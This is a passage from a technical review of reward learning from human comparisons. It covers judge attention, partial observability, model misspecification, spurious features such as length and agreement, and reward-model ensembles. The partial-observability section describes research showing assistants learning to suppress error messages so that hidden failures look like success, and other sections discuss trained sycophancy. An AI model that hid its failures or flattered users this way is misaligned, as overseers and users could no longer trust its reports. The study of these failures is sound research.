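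The reversed explanations are easy to dismiss, because nobody seriously believes that judges try to choose what they like least. Deciding between the first and the fourth is much harder, because both describe ordinary people. Knowledge of psychology can help. Steinhardt and Evans simulated a learner that observes Alice putting off a tedious task until the last of nine days. When the learner assumed she was rational apart from random mistakes, it inferred with high confidence after six days of delay that she didn't care about the task. When it allowed for the possibility that she gave too much weight to immediate effort, as procrastinators do, it never inferred this with confidence.

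### Close or hidden

Suppose a judge has a minute to compare two scripts that back up a folder. Script A copies every file, while script B silently skips any open file. Over many such comparisons, she picks A 55% of the time.

Xing models her log odds of choosing A as

$$\ell = \eta + \beta\,\Delta^*.$$

Here $\Delta^*$ is A's deliberative reward minus B's, and $\beta$ is her attention, or how strongly that difference affects her choice. The default, $\eta$, covers whatever else draws her to A, such as a tidier layout. In the earlier case of careful and careless judges, $\beta$ varied by person or topic, but Xing lets it differ for every pair. A choice rate of 55% means log odds of 0.2, which many combinations of $\Delta^*$, $\beta$ and $\eta$ can produce.

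| Default | Attention | Deliberative gap | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.2 | The scripts are about equally good |
| 0 | 0.1 | 2 | A is much better, but the judge rarely notices |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | −1 | B is better, but the judge likes A's layout |

Both comparisons are hard, the first because the options are close and the second because the difference is hidden. Bradley-Terry treats every 55% as a small gap, so a reward model would rate the script that loses files almost as highly as the one that doesn't. This mistake is dangerous when the comparison is about safety, because the most important flaws may be ones a judge can't see in a minute.

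The formula comes from the economic theory of rational inattention, in which a person weighs the benefit of choosing well against the effort of finding out which option is better. If each unit of information takes effort $\kappa$, then for given evidence, the best strategy is to choose one option over the other with log odds equal to a default value plus the payoff difference divided by $\kappa$. Attention is therefore $1/\kappa$, so a difference that takes ten times as much effort to detect gets a tenth of the attention. The derivation doesn't cover every case, so Xing treats the formula as a simplified description of judges, motivated by the theory.

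No amount of data can separate the three quantities. Xing's proof starts by picking any rewards and any levels of attention. For each pair, we can then set the default to whatever is left over:

$$\eta_{ij} = \ell_{ij} - \beta_{ij}(v_i - v_j),$$

where $v_i$ and $v_j$ are the rewards we picked. The result fits every percentage exactly. If we assume that there are no defaults, the better response must win a majority in each pair where the judge isn't evenly split, so her choices do reveal the order. The sizes of the gaps remain free, because a larger gap with less attention fits just as well. Uneven attention can also produce the three-option reversal, in which the fit ranks two responses against the majority's correct choice.

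### Why a liking for a format becomes reward

If bullet points always raise a response's log odds of being preferred by the same amount, training adds that amount to the response's reward, as it did with the judges' liking for reassurance in the mole example.

A habit of choosing the left-hand response is less harmful than a preference for bullet points, because the developer can randomise which response appears on the left, while bullet points stay with the response wherever it appears.

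Format does more damage when attention is lower, so it matters most where the content is hardest to check. If two responses have format bonuses that differ by $b$, the one with the better format wins unless the other's deliberative reward is higher by at least $b/\beta$, where $\beta$ is attention. A difference of 0.3 in the bonuses can outweigh a deliberative gap of up to 0.3 when attention is 1, and up to 3 when attention is 0.1.

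### How many labels low attention costs

Even without defaults, low attention makes labels far less useful. Suppose a developer knows that one script is better than the other by a gap of $\delta$ but doesn't know which. Xing proves that identifying the better one with an error probability of at most $\alpha$ takes at least

$$n \ge \frac{4(1-2\alpha)^2}{\beta^2\delta^2}$$

independent labels. The square comes from sampling error. When $\beta\delta$ is small, the better script's share of the choices is above 50% by about $\beta\delta/4$. The sampling error in that share shrinks only with the square root of the number of labels, so detecting a lead one tenth as large takes a hundred times as many.

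For a gap of 2, a simple majority vote picks the better script at least 95% of the time with these numbers of labels:

| Attention | Choices for the better script | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 3 |
| 0.1 | 55% | about 270 |
| 0.01 | 50.5% | about 27,000 |

Paying for a few careful judgments can therefore be much cheaper than paying for many quick ones. If a judge needs 20 minutes per judgment to reach an attention of 1 and one minute to reach 0.1, careful judging takes an hour in total and quick judging takes four and a half hours.

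The result also affects how developers choose which pairs to label. In ordinary logistic regression, a label is most informative when the probability is near 50%, so an algorithm designed to reduce the number of labels will select evenly split pairs. Under Xing's model, the information in a label about the gap is $\beta^2 q(1-q)$, where $\beta$ is the judge's attention and $q$ is the probability of choosing A. An even split maximises $q(1-q)$, but with an attention of 0.1 the label carries a hundredth of the information it would at full attention. Such an algorithm could use up its labels on pairs that judges can't evaluate.

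When a judge falls back on a default, collecting more labels can make things worse. If the log odds of her choosing A would otherwise be 0.2, and her liking for B's layout lowers them by 0.3 to −0.1, she will choose A 47.5% of the time. After a few thousand labels, the developer will be confident that B, the script that loses files, is better.

### Seeing only part of what happened

A judge can also pay full attention but lack relevant facts. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who walks to a café, not knowing it has closed. A learner that assumes she knew the opening hours will wrongly infer that she wanted to go for a walk.

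Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study this problem for judges of AI agents. A judge sees a recording $o$, such as a log file, which can leave out much of the run $\zeta$ that produced it. She forms a belief $B(\zeta \mid o)$ about how probable each run is, and values the recording at the expected return under that belief:

$$\bar G(o) = \sum_\zeta B(\zeta \mid o)\,G(\zeta).$$

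Lang and colleagues assume that the judge compares these expected returns by the usual logistic formula. Standard training ignores the difference between a run and its recording, so if a given run always produces the same recording, training assigns the run the value that the judge gave the recording.

In one of their examples, an assistant has installed the drivers for a graphics card. It can stop there, or it can try to install CUDA, a toolkit for running programs on the card, either openly or with a command that suppresses error messages. Stopping and a hidden failure leave identical logs, which show only that the drivers are installed. Stopping is worth 0, an open failure is worth −5, and a hidden failure is worth $-(5+r)$, where $r$ is the extra harm of not knowing about the failure. We set $r$ to 5, and we use "suspicion" for the judge's belief that such a log hides a failure.

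| What happened | True value | Value to a judge with 20% suspicion | Value to a judge with 60% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant stopped | 0 | −2 | −6 |
| It tried and failed openly | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| It tried and hid the failure | −10 | −2 | −6 |

If the judge assigns a 20% probability to a hidden failure, hiding one raises its apparent value from −5 to −2, so training teaches the assistant to suppress errors. Hiding a failure raises its apparent value whenever that probability is below $5/(5+r)$, which is 50% here.

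A more suspicious judge causes a different problem. When the judge's suspicion is 60%, hiding a failure no longer helps the assistant, but an honest decision to stop also looks worse to the judge than an open failure. Training then teaches the assistant to attempt the installation openly even when it will almost certainly fail, because only an open attempt clears it of suspicion.

Lang and colleagues call the first behaviour deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. They prove that at least one of them must occur whenever standard training on such recordings produces a suboptimal assistant. This is because a run's apparent value equals its true value, plus any overestimate, minus any underestimate. If the trained assistant looks at least as good as the best one but is actually worse, it must cause larger overestimates or smaller underestimates on average.

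In another of their examples, no level of trust from the judge gives the right result. The assistant can install a Python package quietly, so that the log shows only errors, or verbosely, which adds a success message that the user would prefer not to read. A quiet success leaves the same empty log as not trying, and a quiet failure looks worse. Training therefore never favours the quiet installation, even when it is the best choice. The assistant instead learns not to try if the judge trusts that an empty log means success, and to install verbosely if the judge doubts it.

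This analysis holds the judge's beliefs fixed. If she knew exactly how the assistant behaves and reasoned perfectly, her errors would cancel on average. In practice, training changes the assistant's behaviour, and a judge who has never caught a hidden failure may not become more suspicious. Lang and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 as evidence that deceptive behaviour emerges when judges see only part of what happened or have limited time.

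### When modelling beliefs restores the reward

A developer who knows the judge's beliefs can try to reverse their effect on the comparisons. The comparisons then determine every recording's expected return, up to a constant. Lang and colleagues prove that the comparisons also determine every run's return, up to a constant, if and only if every change to the states' rewards that alters some run's return also alters some recording's expected return.

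The package example meets this condition. Suppose that when the log shows nothing after Python, the judge gives a 70% probability to a quiet success, and her choices imply that this log is worth 3.5 more than stopping. The value of stopping can be calculated from other logs. A failed attempt can appear in the log before or after Python is installed, so comparisons show how much a failure lowers a log's value. Adding that amount back to the value of a log with Python and a failure gives the value of stopping after Python. The quiet success must then be worth 3.5 divided by 0.7, or 5, more than stopping.

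The CUDA example doesn't meet this condition. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors. If the judge thinks that 10% of these logs involve suppression, we can add 90 to the reward for success with suppression and subtract 10 from the reward for success without it, and the judge's expected return for each log stays the same. A learner that settled on those rewards would train the assistant to suppress errors every time.

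If the condition holds, small errors about the judge's beliefs cause only small errors in the returns. A developer who thought the judge put the probability of a quiet success at 60%, when she actually put it at 70%, would estimate its value as 5.8 instead of 5. But Lang and colleagues consider it an open question how to find out what a judge believes. Her beliefs are part of what Armstrong and Mindermann call the planner, so a developer can't infer them from her choices without some further assumption.

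### How accurate the model of the judge must be

No model of a judge will be exactly right, so it matters whether small errors in the model cause only small errors in the learned reward. Most of the theory on this question concerns demonstrations (recordings of what a person does), not comparisons.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that when actions vary continuously, a person's behaviour can be arbitrarily close to the assumed model of it in every situation while the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half its largest possible value. In their construction, the person's behaviour differs from the model at exactly the recorded actions. For example, a driver might be unusually likely to turn the wheel by exactly 12.7 degrees but not by 12.6. They consider this unlikely in practice, which seems right.

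For the encouraging result, let $\theta^*$ be the parameters of the true reward and $\tilde\theta$ the inferred ones. Then, on average over data sets,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\,D,$$

where $D$ is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the person's behaviour and the model. Halving $D$ therefore halves the bound. The constant $c$ measures how sharply the probability of an action depends on the reward. The bound requires that if raising a reward makes an action less likely, raising it further never makes the action more likely again. Hong and colleagues give a navigation example that violates this, but in their tests, with simulated biases and real human demonstrations, small errors in the model didn't cause large errors in the reward.

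The bound also depends on attention. For a single comparison, $c$ can't exceed $\beta^2/4$, so cutting attention to a tenth makes the guarantee at least a hundred times weaker.

Skalse and Abate (2024) reach a much more pessimistic conclusion in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They prove that if behaviour changes continuously with the reward, no model can guarantee a roughly correct reward after even a tiny error in the observed behaviour. In a comparison of A and B, for example, a judge chooses A 50.25% of the time if its reward is 0.01 above B's and 49.75% of the time if it is 0.01 below, so an error of half a percentage point is enough to reverse the order.

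Much of the disagreement comes from how the two papers measure error. Hong and colleagues use the squared distance between the parameters, which is tiny here. Skalse and Abate use a distance that ignores the overall size of the rewards and depends on how they rank different ways of behaving, so a complete reversal counts as the largest possible error. The better measure depends on why the gap is small. Reversing the order does little harm if the judge hardly cares, but it could do a lot if she didn't notice that one script loses files.

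Skalse and Abate also show that the learner can make large errors if it assumes a slightly wrong discount factor. In the earlier bug-fixing example, the agent earned 0 for diagnosing the fault, 4 for repairing it and 1 for a quick patch, with a discount factor of 0.5. Rewards of 500 for the diagnosis and −996 for the repair would give the same total of 2, so they fit the agent's choices between the two routes equally well. But if the discount factor is really 0.51, those rewards make diagnosing and repairing the fault worth about −8, and the patch becomes the better choice. A slightly wrong model of how actions lead to results can cause similar errors. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the rewards to moderate values might help. Neither problem arises when a judge rates a single response. Skalse and Abate also note that a wrong inverse temperature is harmless if it is the same everywhere.

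*Human irrationality* (2021) found in simulations that biases sometimes made a person's reward easier to infer, provided the learner knew which bias the person had. When the learner instead assumed the person was making random mistakes, that assumption did far more harm than the biases themselves. For example, a person who looks only four steps ahead may walk to a small nearby reward because she can't see a larger one further away. A learner that assumes she saw both will infer that the nearby reward is worth almost as much as the larger one.

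Developers can't rely on predictive accuracy to find such mistakes. Steinhardt and Evans imagine somebody who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which she enjoys boring tasks correctly predicts her behavior on 99% of days. A model that includes the goal but gets a few details wrong could easily do worse.

### Response times

A developer can't tell from choices alone whether two options were close or the judge was paying little attention, and so needs another measurement. Response time is an obvious candidate, because people tend to decide faster when one option is clearly better.

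Xing tested this on an existing data set in which 25 people made 31,854 choices between two tilted bars, picking the one closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so the true gap between the bars in closeness to the target is known for each choice. On average, people took 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close to the target and 1.4 seconds when the gap was largest. A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the gap. The response time carried 0.035 bits about the size.

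That is decent evidence that response times measure something choices don't, but weaker evidence that they can expose hidden differences, because nothing in this task was hidden the way a bug in a script is. A judge who doesn't notice the bug might choose quickly because she likes the layout, and her speed would then look like a strong preference.

Kaufmann and colleagues used response times to train reward models. Their method, ResponseRank, sorts comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains the model to score the two responses further apart when the judge chose faster. It sorts only within a group, such as one judge's comparisons, because some people are slower than others. With simulated response times, the method needed 61% to 83% as much data as ordinary Bradley-Terry training to do equally well.

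Real response times didn't help when Kaufmann and colleagues used MultiPref, a data set in which 227 crowdworkers compared chatbot responses, with four judgements for each pair. They suspect that the times were misleading because the workers also had to rate the strength of each preference and explain it. Using the workers' strength ratings raised accuracy on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, by 0.6 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

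Agreement between the four workers was more useful. When the method treated unanimous choices as stronger preferences, accuracy on RewardBench 2 rose by 3.0 points, and the method matched ordinary training with about 30% fewer pairs. But measuring agreement takes several judgements per pair, and it doesn't show whether the workers share an insight or a bias, such as a liking for bullet points.

### Known reliability and help for judges

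Another approach is to measure attention directly by giving judges pairs whose true gap experts have already established. If a judge has an attention of 0.1 and no default, the developer can read her log odds of 0.2 as a gap of 2. The developer can also give more weight to better judges. In the bar experiment, the most sensitive participant's choices responded six times as strongly to the true gap as the least sensitive one's. Near an even split, each of her choices therefore carried 36 times as much information about the gap. But attention also varies between pairs, and a judge who is good at spotting typos may be bad at spotting lost files.

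Developers can also try to raise judges' attention. Researchers in scalable oversight look for ways to help people judge work that they couldn't evaluate alone, for example by having AI systems debate its merits in front of them. In Xing's model, such help is valuable to the extent that it increases $\beta$ on the comparisons that matter. Experiments still need to establish whether particular kinds of help do this.

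Giving the judge help can also reveal which comparisons were hard because the difference was hidden. Suppose she picks script A 55% of the time after a minute's reading, and 80% of the time when she also has the results of a test run. Her log odds rise from 0.2 to 1.4. If her default hasn't changed, the rise must come from extra attention to a real difference, so A is better. If she had stayed at 55%, the scripts would more likely be close in quality, although the test might have missed the flaw.

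The assumption that the default stays the same is the weak point. In the bar experiment, each extra second people spent looking at one bar instead of the other was associated with a 0.91 increase in the log odds of choosing it, about as much as a one-step difference in quality. People may look longer at what they are already inclined to choose, so this doesn't prove that looking changed their choices. But an assistant that directs the judge's attention to one script might influence her choice without helping her understand how the scripts differ.

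Paying closer attention doesn't help when the record is incomplete. In the CUDA example, reading the log more carefully wouldn't reveal a suppressed error. The developer would have to change the log to record every command and whether it succeeded. The judge could then tell stopping from a hidden failure.

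## When the reward tracks features that only accompany what judges value

The fitted reward can be wrong even when a judge is fully attentive, sees everything that happened and chooses exactly as Bradley-Terry predicts. This happens when an easily produced feature, such as length, a confident tone or agreement with the user, usually accompanies the quality she cares about. Several rewards then predict her choices almost equally well but give very different scores to responses that have the feature without the quality.

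### Correct answers that are usually long

Suppose judges compare answers to factual questions. Each pair has one correct answer and one wrong one, and the correct answer is long and the wrong one short in 95% of pairs. In the rest, the lengths are reversed. Judges care only about correctness, which adds 2 to an answer's reward, so they choose the correct answer 88% of the time. Here is how that reward compares with two others.

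| Reward | Predicted choice of the correct answer when it is longer | Predicted choice of the correct answer when it is shorter | Accuracy on new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 for correct | 88% | 88% | 88.1% |
| 1 for correct, 1 for long | 88% | 50% | 86.2% |
| 2 for long | 88% | 12% | 84.3% |

Out of 1,000 comparisons, about 950 are equally probable under all three rewards. These determine the sum of the weights on correctness and length to within about 0.2, but only the other 50 provide evidence about how that sum is divided. With so few, the 95% range for the weight on length runs from about −0.4 to 0.4. If the two features coincided in every pair, no number of comparisons could determine the division. Likewise, no number of comparisons can determine the weight on "this is code" when judges compare programs only with programs.

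That range assumes the reward model receives both features as inputs. A neural network has to infer them from the text, and counting words is much easier than checking facts. Length alone reduces the loss, relative to guessing, by more than three quarters as much as the true reward would. A network could therefore learn length early and gain little from then learning correctness. Its developer might be satisfied with 84% accuracy, since no reward can do better than 88%.

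### Do the judges like long answers?

The reward in the middle row could also be the true one. Judges who like length for its own sake as much as correctness would choose the same way in 95% of pairs. The developer could find out by collecting 100 more comparisons in which the correct answer is shorter. Judges who care only about correctness would choose the correct answer about 88 times, and judges who also like length would choose it about 50 times.

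If the judges don't care about length, training on the extra comparisons also fixes the problem by moving the weight on length towards zero. If they do like length, more comparisons will only confirm it, and the developer then has to overrule them by changing the instructions, hiring other judges or subtracting something from the reward of long answers. The developer needs a reason from outside the data to do this, because the comparisons can't show whether the judges' preference is a lazy default of the kind Xing describes or reflects a real wish among readers for fuller explanations.

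Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study judges who favour agreement itself. Sycophancy here means endorsing a user's false belief. A judge may favour an agreeing answer because she finds it more supportive or because she shares the user's misconception. They conjecture that the effect of shared misconceptions is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses, but they haven't tested this.

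They prove that if the Bradley-Terry model holds, agreeing responses get a higher average reward than correcting ones exactly when the average log odds of choosing the agreeing response over the correcting one are positive. Agreement can therefore win in most pairs and still get the lower average reward. Suppose the agreeing response wins 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the correction is excellent. The average log odds are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so correcting responses get the higher average reward.

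### Robots that learned the wrong reward

Causal confusion occurs when a learner relies on something that accompanies a cause instead of the cause itself. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied this in three simulated robot tasks, each with a known true reward. They recorded an expert robot while replacing some of its actions with random ones, to get both good and bad runs. A program then labelled 52,326 pairs of runs using the true reward, so the labels couldn't reflect a preference for an irrelevant feature. They fitted a reward to the labels and trained a new robot on it.

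| Task | Accuracy of the learned reward on test pairs | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In every task, these robots scored higher on the learned reward than robots trained on the true reward did, so their training didn't cause the failures. In the feeding task, the spoon had nearly always approached the mouth from the front. The learned reward kept rising as the spoon continued in that direction past the mouth, so the robot carried food towards the back of the patient's head. In the reaching task, high rewards in the recordings coincided with slightly higher speeds, and the robot learned to fold its arm and spin.

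Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds from the reward model greatly improved reaching. It didn't help with feeding, where the misleading feature was the position of the spoon, which a reward for feeding needs. Removing information about the food, which is also relevant, cut success from 97.3% to 4.0%, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled what was on it. For scratching, neither more data nor a larger network solved the problem, but performance rose sharply when the researchers added an input that recorded whether the robot had scratched the itch.

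Noise in the labels also led to much worse behaviour while accuracy on held-out pairs stayed high. Some reward models with 99.5% accuracy produced worse robot behaviour than models with 98.5%. The tasks and networks were small, but the labels came from a known true reward, so the experiment is good evidence that high held-out accuracy doesn't rule out causal confusion.

### Length, confidence and agreement in language models

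Researchers noticed the effect of length early in language models. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) credits Singhal and colleagues and Park and colleagues with showing that learned rewards rise with response length and that models trained on those rewards become wordy. According to Shapira and colleagues, Sharma and colleagues found that people were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for its truthfulness and other qualities. This suggests that the judges liked agreement itself, although a study can control only for measured qualities.

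More recent reward models still have related faults. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested one reward model from 2023 and four from near the top of the RewardBench 2 rankings. For each of many school mathematics problems, the test used a concise correct answer, a wrong answer of similar length, and a padded version of the correct answer, nearly three times as long. A model that ignores length should rank both correct versions above the wrong answer equally often. The 2023 model ranked the concise version above the wrong answer no more often than chance, but usually ranked the padded version above it. Several of the newer models had the opposite fault and ranked the wrong answer above the correct one more often when the correct one was padded. Their developers had selected training data to remove the bias toward length, and seem to have overcorrected.

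Reward models also favored confident answers. Their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". To test whether they favored agreement with the user, the researchers kept only the questions that a reward model got right unaided and then had the user suggest a wrong answer. The models favored the wrong suggestion between 24% and 63% of the time, and one of the recent models did so 58% of the time.

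Shapira and colleagues found a similar problem. For each of many prompts in which the user was mistaken, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. Neither test can show whether the original judges liked agreement or whether agreement merely accompanied good answers in their data, so a developer can't use these tests to decide which remedy to use.

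### Why different random seeds give different rewards

A random seed determines a network's starting parameters, among other things. In the example of long and correct answers, one training run might settle on a weight of 1.6 for correctness and 0.4 for length, and another on 1 for each. The two resulting models make identical predictions for 95% of pairs. But given a short correct answer and a long wrong one, the first model scores the correct answer 1.2 higher, while the second scores them equally. The data do little to favour either set of weights, so the seed can determine which one a run learns.

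Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured this with 25 reward models for each task and model size. They trained five language models from scratch with different seeds, then turned each into five reward models, again with different seeds. On summaries of Reddit posts, the largest reward models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. But when two reward models built on different language models each picked the best of 16 new responses, they picked different ones more than half the time. Reward models built on the same language model agreed more, presumably because they inherited the same representations of text. Disagreement grew as reinforcement learning moved the responses away from those in the training data.

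Even retraining only the last layer can make a large difference. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports on ten such layers trained on the same data over one frozen language model. The variance of the ten scores for a given response averaged more than 4, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2, as large as the reward for correctness in the example. Part of the variance could come from the arbitrary constant for each prompt, but the researchers ruled that out as the whole explanation.

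### What an ensemble can detect

An ensemble is a group of reward models whose scores the developer combines, for example by averaging them. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) explains why this can help. Far from the training data, the comparisons barely constrain a reward model, so it can give very high scores to bad outcomes. If the models overrate different outcomes, averaging lowers those scores. In one small simulated environment, ensembles of five models eliminated the failures that occurred when new agents trained on a single learned reward.

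The members of an ensemble need to make different errors. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) copies one language model several times, gives each copy a random final layer and trains it on a random half of the comparisons. All the copies therefore inherit whatever the original model represents badly. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles built on separately trained language models generalised better than ensembles that shared one, and that both did better than single reward models. They also had to push the two rewards in each training pair towards a sum of zero, because the median across members is meaningless if each member adds its own arbitrary constant to the rewards for a prompt.

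But all the members can make the same mistake. In one of their examples, every member gave a good score to a long-winded reply that didn't answer the question. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, separate each member's error on a response into a shared part $c$ and an individual part $u_j$, all independent of one another. For $J$ members with equally large individual errors,

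$$\text{variance of the average's error} = \operatorname{Var}(c) + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(u)}{J}, \qquad \text{expected disagreement} = \frac{J-1}{J}\operatorname{Var}(u).$$

Disagreement therefore depends only on the individual errors, which averaging reduces. It doesn't reveal the shared error, which remains after averaging. Take an ensemble of five in which the shared error and the individual errors each have a variance of 1. Its disagreement is 0.8, and the variance of its average error is 1.2. With no shared error and an individual variance of 4, the disagreement is four times as high, at 3.2, but the variance of the average error is lower, at 0.8.

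The developer also can't find the shared error by studying the scores. If every member adds 1 to the score of a long answer, the scores are the same as if long answers really were better by 1. Afrin and Shihab prove that detecting such an error requires some outside measure of quality or a further assumption. For mathematics, the outside measure could be a program that checks the answers. If the outside measure is itself noisy, its noise looks the same as a shared error, so they propose using two measures whose mistakes are independent.

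### Changing one feature at a time

To separate length from correctness, a developer can make pairs that differ only in length, such as a correct answer and a padded version of it. In the earlier example, judgements of 100 such pairs would measure the weight on length about as precisely as the original 1,000 comparisons. Judges' comparisons of the two versions show whether they like length. If the developer instead marks every pair as a tie herself, she is adding her own view that length is worthless. Either way, she relies on the editor to have changed nothing else of value, and padding could easily make an explanation clearer or more tedious.

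Fein and colleagues use such pairs without retraining the reward model:

1. They run the model on both versions of many answers and record its activations, the numbers that its last layer turns into a reward.
2. They subtract the average activations for the concise answers from the average for the padded ones. Scaled to length 1, the result is a direction $p$ that represents padding.
3. For any new response with activations $h$, they compute the reward from $h - (p \cdot h)\,p$, which has no component in that direction.

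On RewardBench 2, this cut the rank correlation between length and reward from 0.61 to 0.07 in the 2023 model. The average accuracy of the five reward models fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. When the models chose the best of 64 answers to mathematics problems, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. Removing a direction for hedging also reduced the preference for confident wrong answers.

The method works less well when the feature carries information about quality. In one reward model, removing the directions for stated confidence raised the correlation between correctness and the preferred level of confidence from 0.18 to 0.39. In another, the same operation lowered it from 0.27 to 0.10, although removing only half of each component raised it to 0.33. For agreement, the researchers found no setting that reduced agreement with wrong suggestions without reducing agreement with right ones or causing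 other harm. A correct answer has to agree with the user when she is right, so agreement carries some information about quality.

### Subtracting a known feature

If judges like a feature that the developer considers worthless, she can subtract it from the reward:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,\phi(x,y),$$

where $\phi$ measures the feature and $\lambda$ is the size of the penalty. The developer has to supply both the judgement that the feature shouldn't count and the right value of $\lambda$.

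The penalty is easiest to apply when the reward is already a weighted sum of named features. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fitted such a reward to choices that Gemma, an open language model from Google, made when given Anthropic's published principles for its Claude models. The fitted weight on sycophancy was positive, even though those principles explicitly discourage it. Penalising sycophancy made all three models tested less sensitive to users' stated opinions, and the effect held on kinds of text left out of training. The paper suggests that developers could also fix the sign of each weight in advance.

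Shapira and colleagues work out the smallest penalty that stops training from making a model more sycophantic than it was at the start. With $\tau$ as the weight on drifting from the starting model, it is

$$\lambda(x) = \tau \log \frac{\text{average of } e^{r/\tau} \text{ over agreeing responses}}{\text{average of } e^{r/\tau} \text{ over correcting responses}},$$

or zero if that is negative. If every agreeing response scores 1 more than every correcting one, the penalty is 1. It applies only when the user's belief is false, so the developer needs a way to detect both false beliefs and agreement with them. Users often imply their beliefs instead of stating them, and a model in training may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. The authors derived this penalty but didn't test it, though they cite earlier experiments in which a similar one reduced sycophancy.

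A penalty on one feature can also increase reliance on another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with a recent reward model and subtracted a length penalty from the reward. With the largest penalty, responses shortened on average from 204 to 170 tokens (words or word fragments). But the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy didn't change, so reinforcement learning alone didn't cause the shift. Shorter answers have less room for hedging, and reward models tend to score unhedged answers higher.

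Length is also linked to agreement. Eight language models wrote 14,375 responses to people who described a personal conflict and whom other readers had blamed for it. The responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the rest. A length penalty could therefore favour flattery, although sycophancy didn't change significantly in the training experiment.

The developer may miss such side effects if she checks the corrected reward only on a fixed set of responses. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on such a set can guarantee that a correction will work, even when the true reward is known, because the same correction can succeed with one starting model and fail with another. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with enough evidence to rule out a shift to another feature. That evidence must include measurements of other features,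 such as confidence and sycophancy, in the trained model's responses.

A check for length bias can mislead when it pools responses to different prompts, because the correlation then partly reflects the arbitrary constant for each prompt, which has no effect on which response wins. In a retest, a published method for removing the overall relationship between reward and length reduced the average correlation across all responses from 0.32 to 0.04. But among responses to the same prompt, all four recent reward models then tended to give longer ones lower scores, and in three of them the correlation was stronger than before the correction.

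### Letting training find the irrelevant features

The remaining approach works without anyone naming the irrelevant features. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) splits a reward model's internal representation of a response into a "causal" part and a "non-causal" part. Only the causal part determines the reward, and training penalizes it for holding more information than it needs. A second network is trained to predict the judges' choices from the non-causal part, while the rest of the model is trained to make those predictions fail. The original representation must still be recoverable from the two parts together.

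Compared with ordinary training, this raised accuracy from 67.9% to 70.1% on mathematics and from 70.6% to 72.3% on dialogue, with somewhat larger gains on unfamiliar data sets. The reward also varied much less with length. A model trained on this reward by reinforcement learning solved 74.0% of the mathematics problems, compared with 67.8% for one trained on an ordinary reward.

The weakness is that the method learns the split from the same choices that caused the confusion. If length predicts 84% of choices, the second network will use it when it appears in the non-causal part, and training will remove it from that part. Length then moves to the causal part unless the limit on information discards it. Nothing in the method guarantees that it will discard length and keep correctness.

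Yang and colleagues added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the winning responses in the training data and 20% of the losing ones. When they tested the reward models on pairs where the phrase appeared at random, accuracy fell by 11.4 points with ordinary training and by only 1.7 points with the factored method. But when just one response in a training pair had the phrase, the odds that it was the winner were 16 times what its content alone would imply. Judges who gave the phrase a reward of 2.77 would have produced the same pattern. The method therefore couldn't have learned from the labels that the phrase was irrelevant, and must have ignored it for some other reason, such as the limit on information. If the judges had wanted a polite opening, ignoring the phrase would have been an error.

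Judges can supply some of the missing information by giving their reasons. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, studied generative reward models, which write a critique of both responses before choosing one. Correct choices came with flawed critiques 26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44% of the time for a smaller open model. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded all the critiques, including its own, by comparing each with a human one, and it may have counted some valid but different points as flaws. When the researchers also rewarded critiques whose main points matched a person's, both models they trained chose more accurately than with rewards for correct choices alone.

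In the example of long and correct answers, a judge who writes that an answer has the wrong date gives evidence about correctness even when the correct answer is also the longer one. The other 950 comparisons could then help separate the two features, if judges know and report their real reasons.

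## What happens when the fitted reward is optimised

Some errors in a fitted reward don't affect the assistant that a developer trains with it, while others ruin the assistant even though they barely lower the reward model's test accuracy. An error's effect depends partly on how the developer uses the reward. She can have the assistant write several responses and keep the one with the highest reward, or use reinforcement learning to make high-reward responses more likely.

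### The policy that training aims for

Reinforcement learning usually maximises reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. For a single prompt, with the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and the penalty weight $\tau$ from direct preference optimisation, that quantity is

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \tau\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

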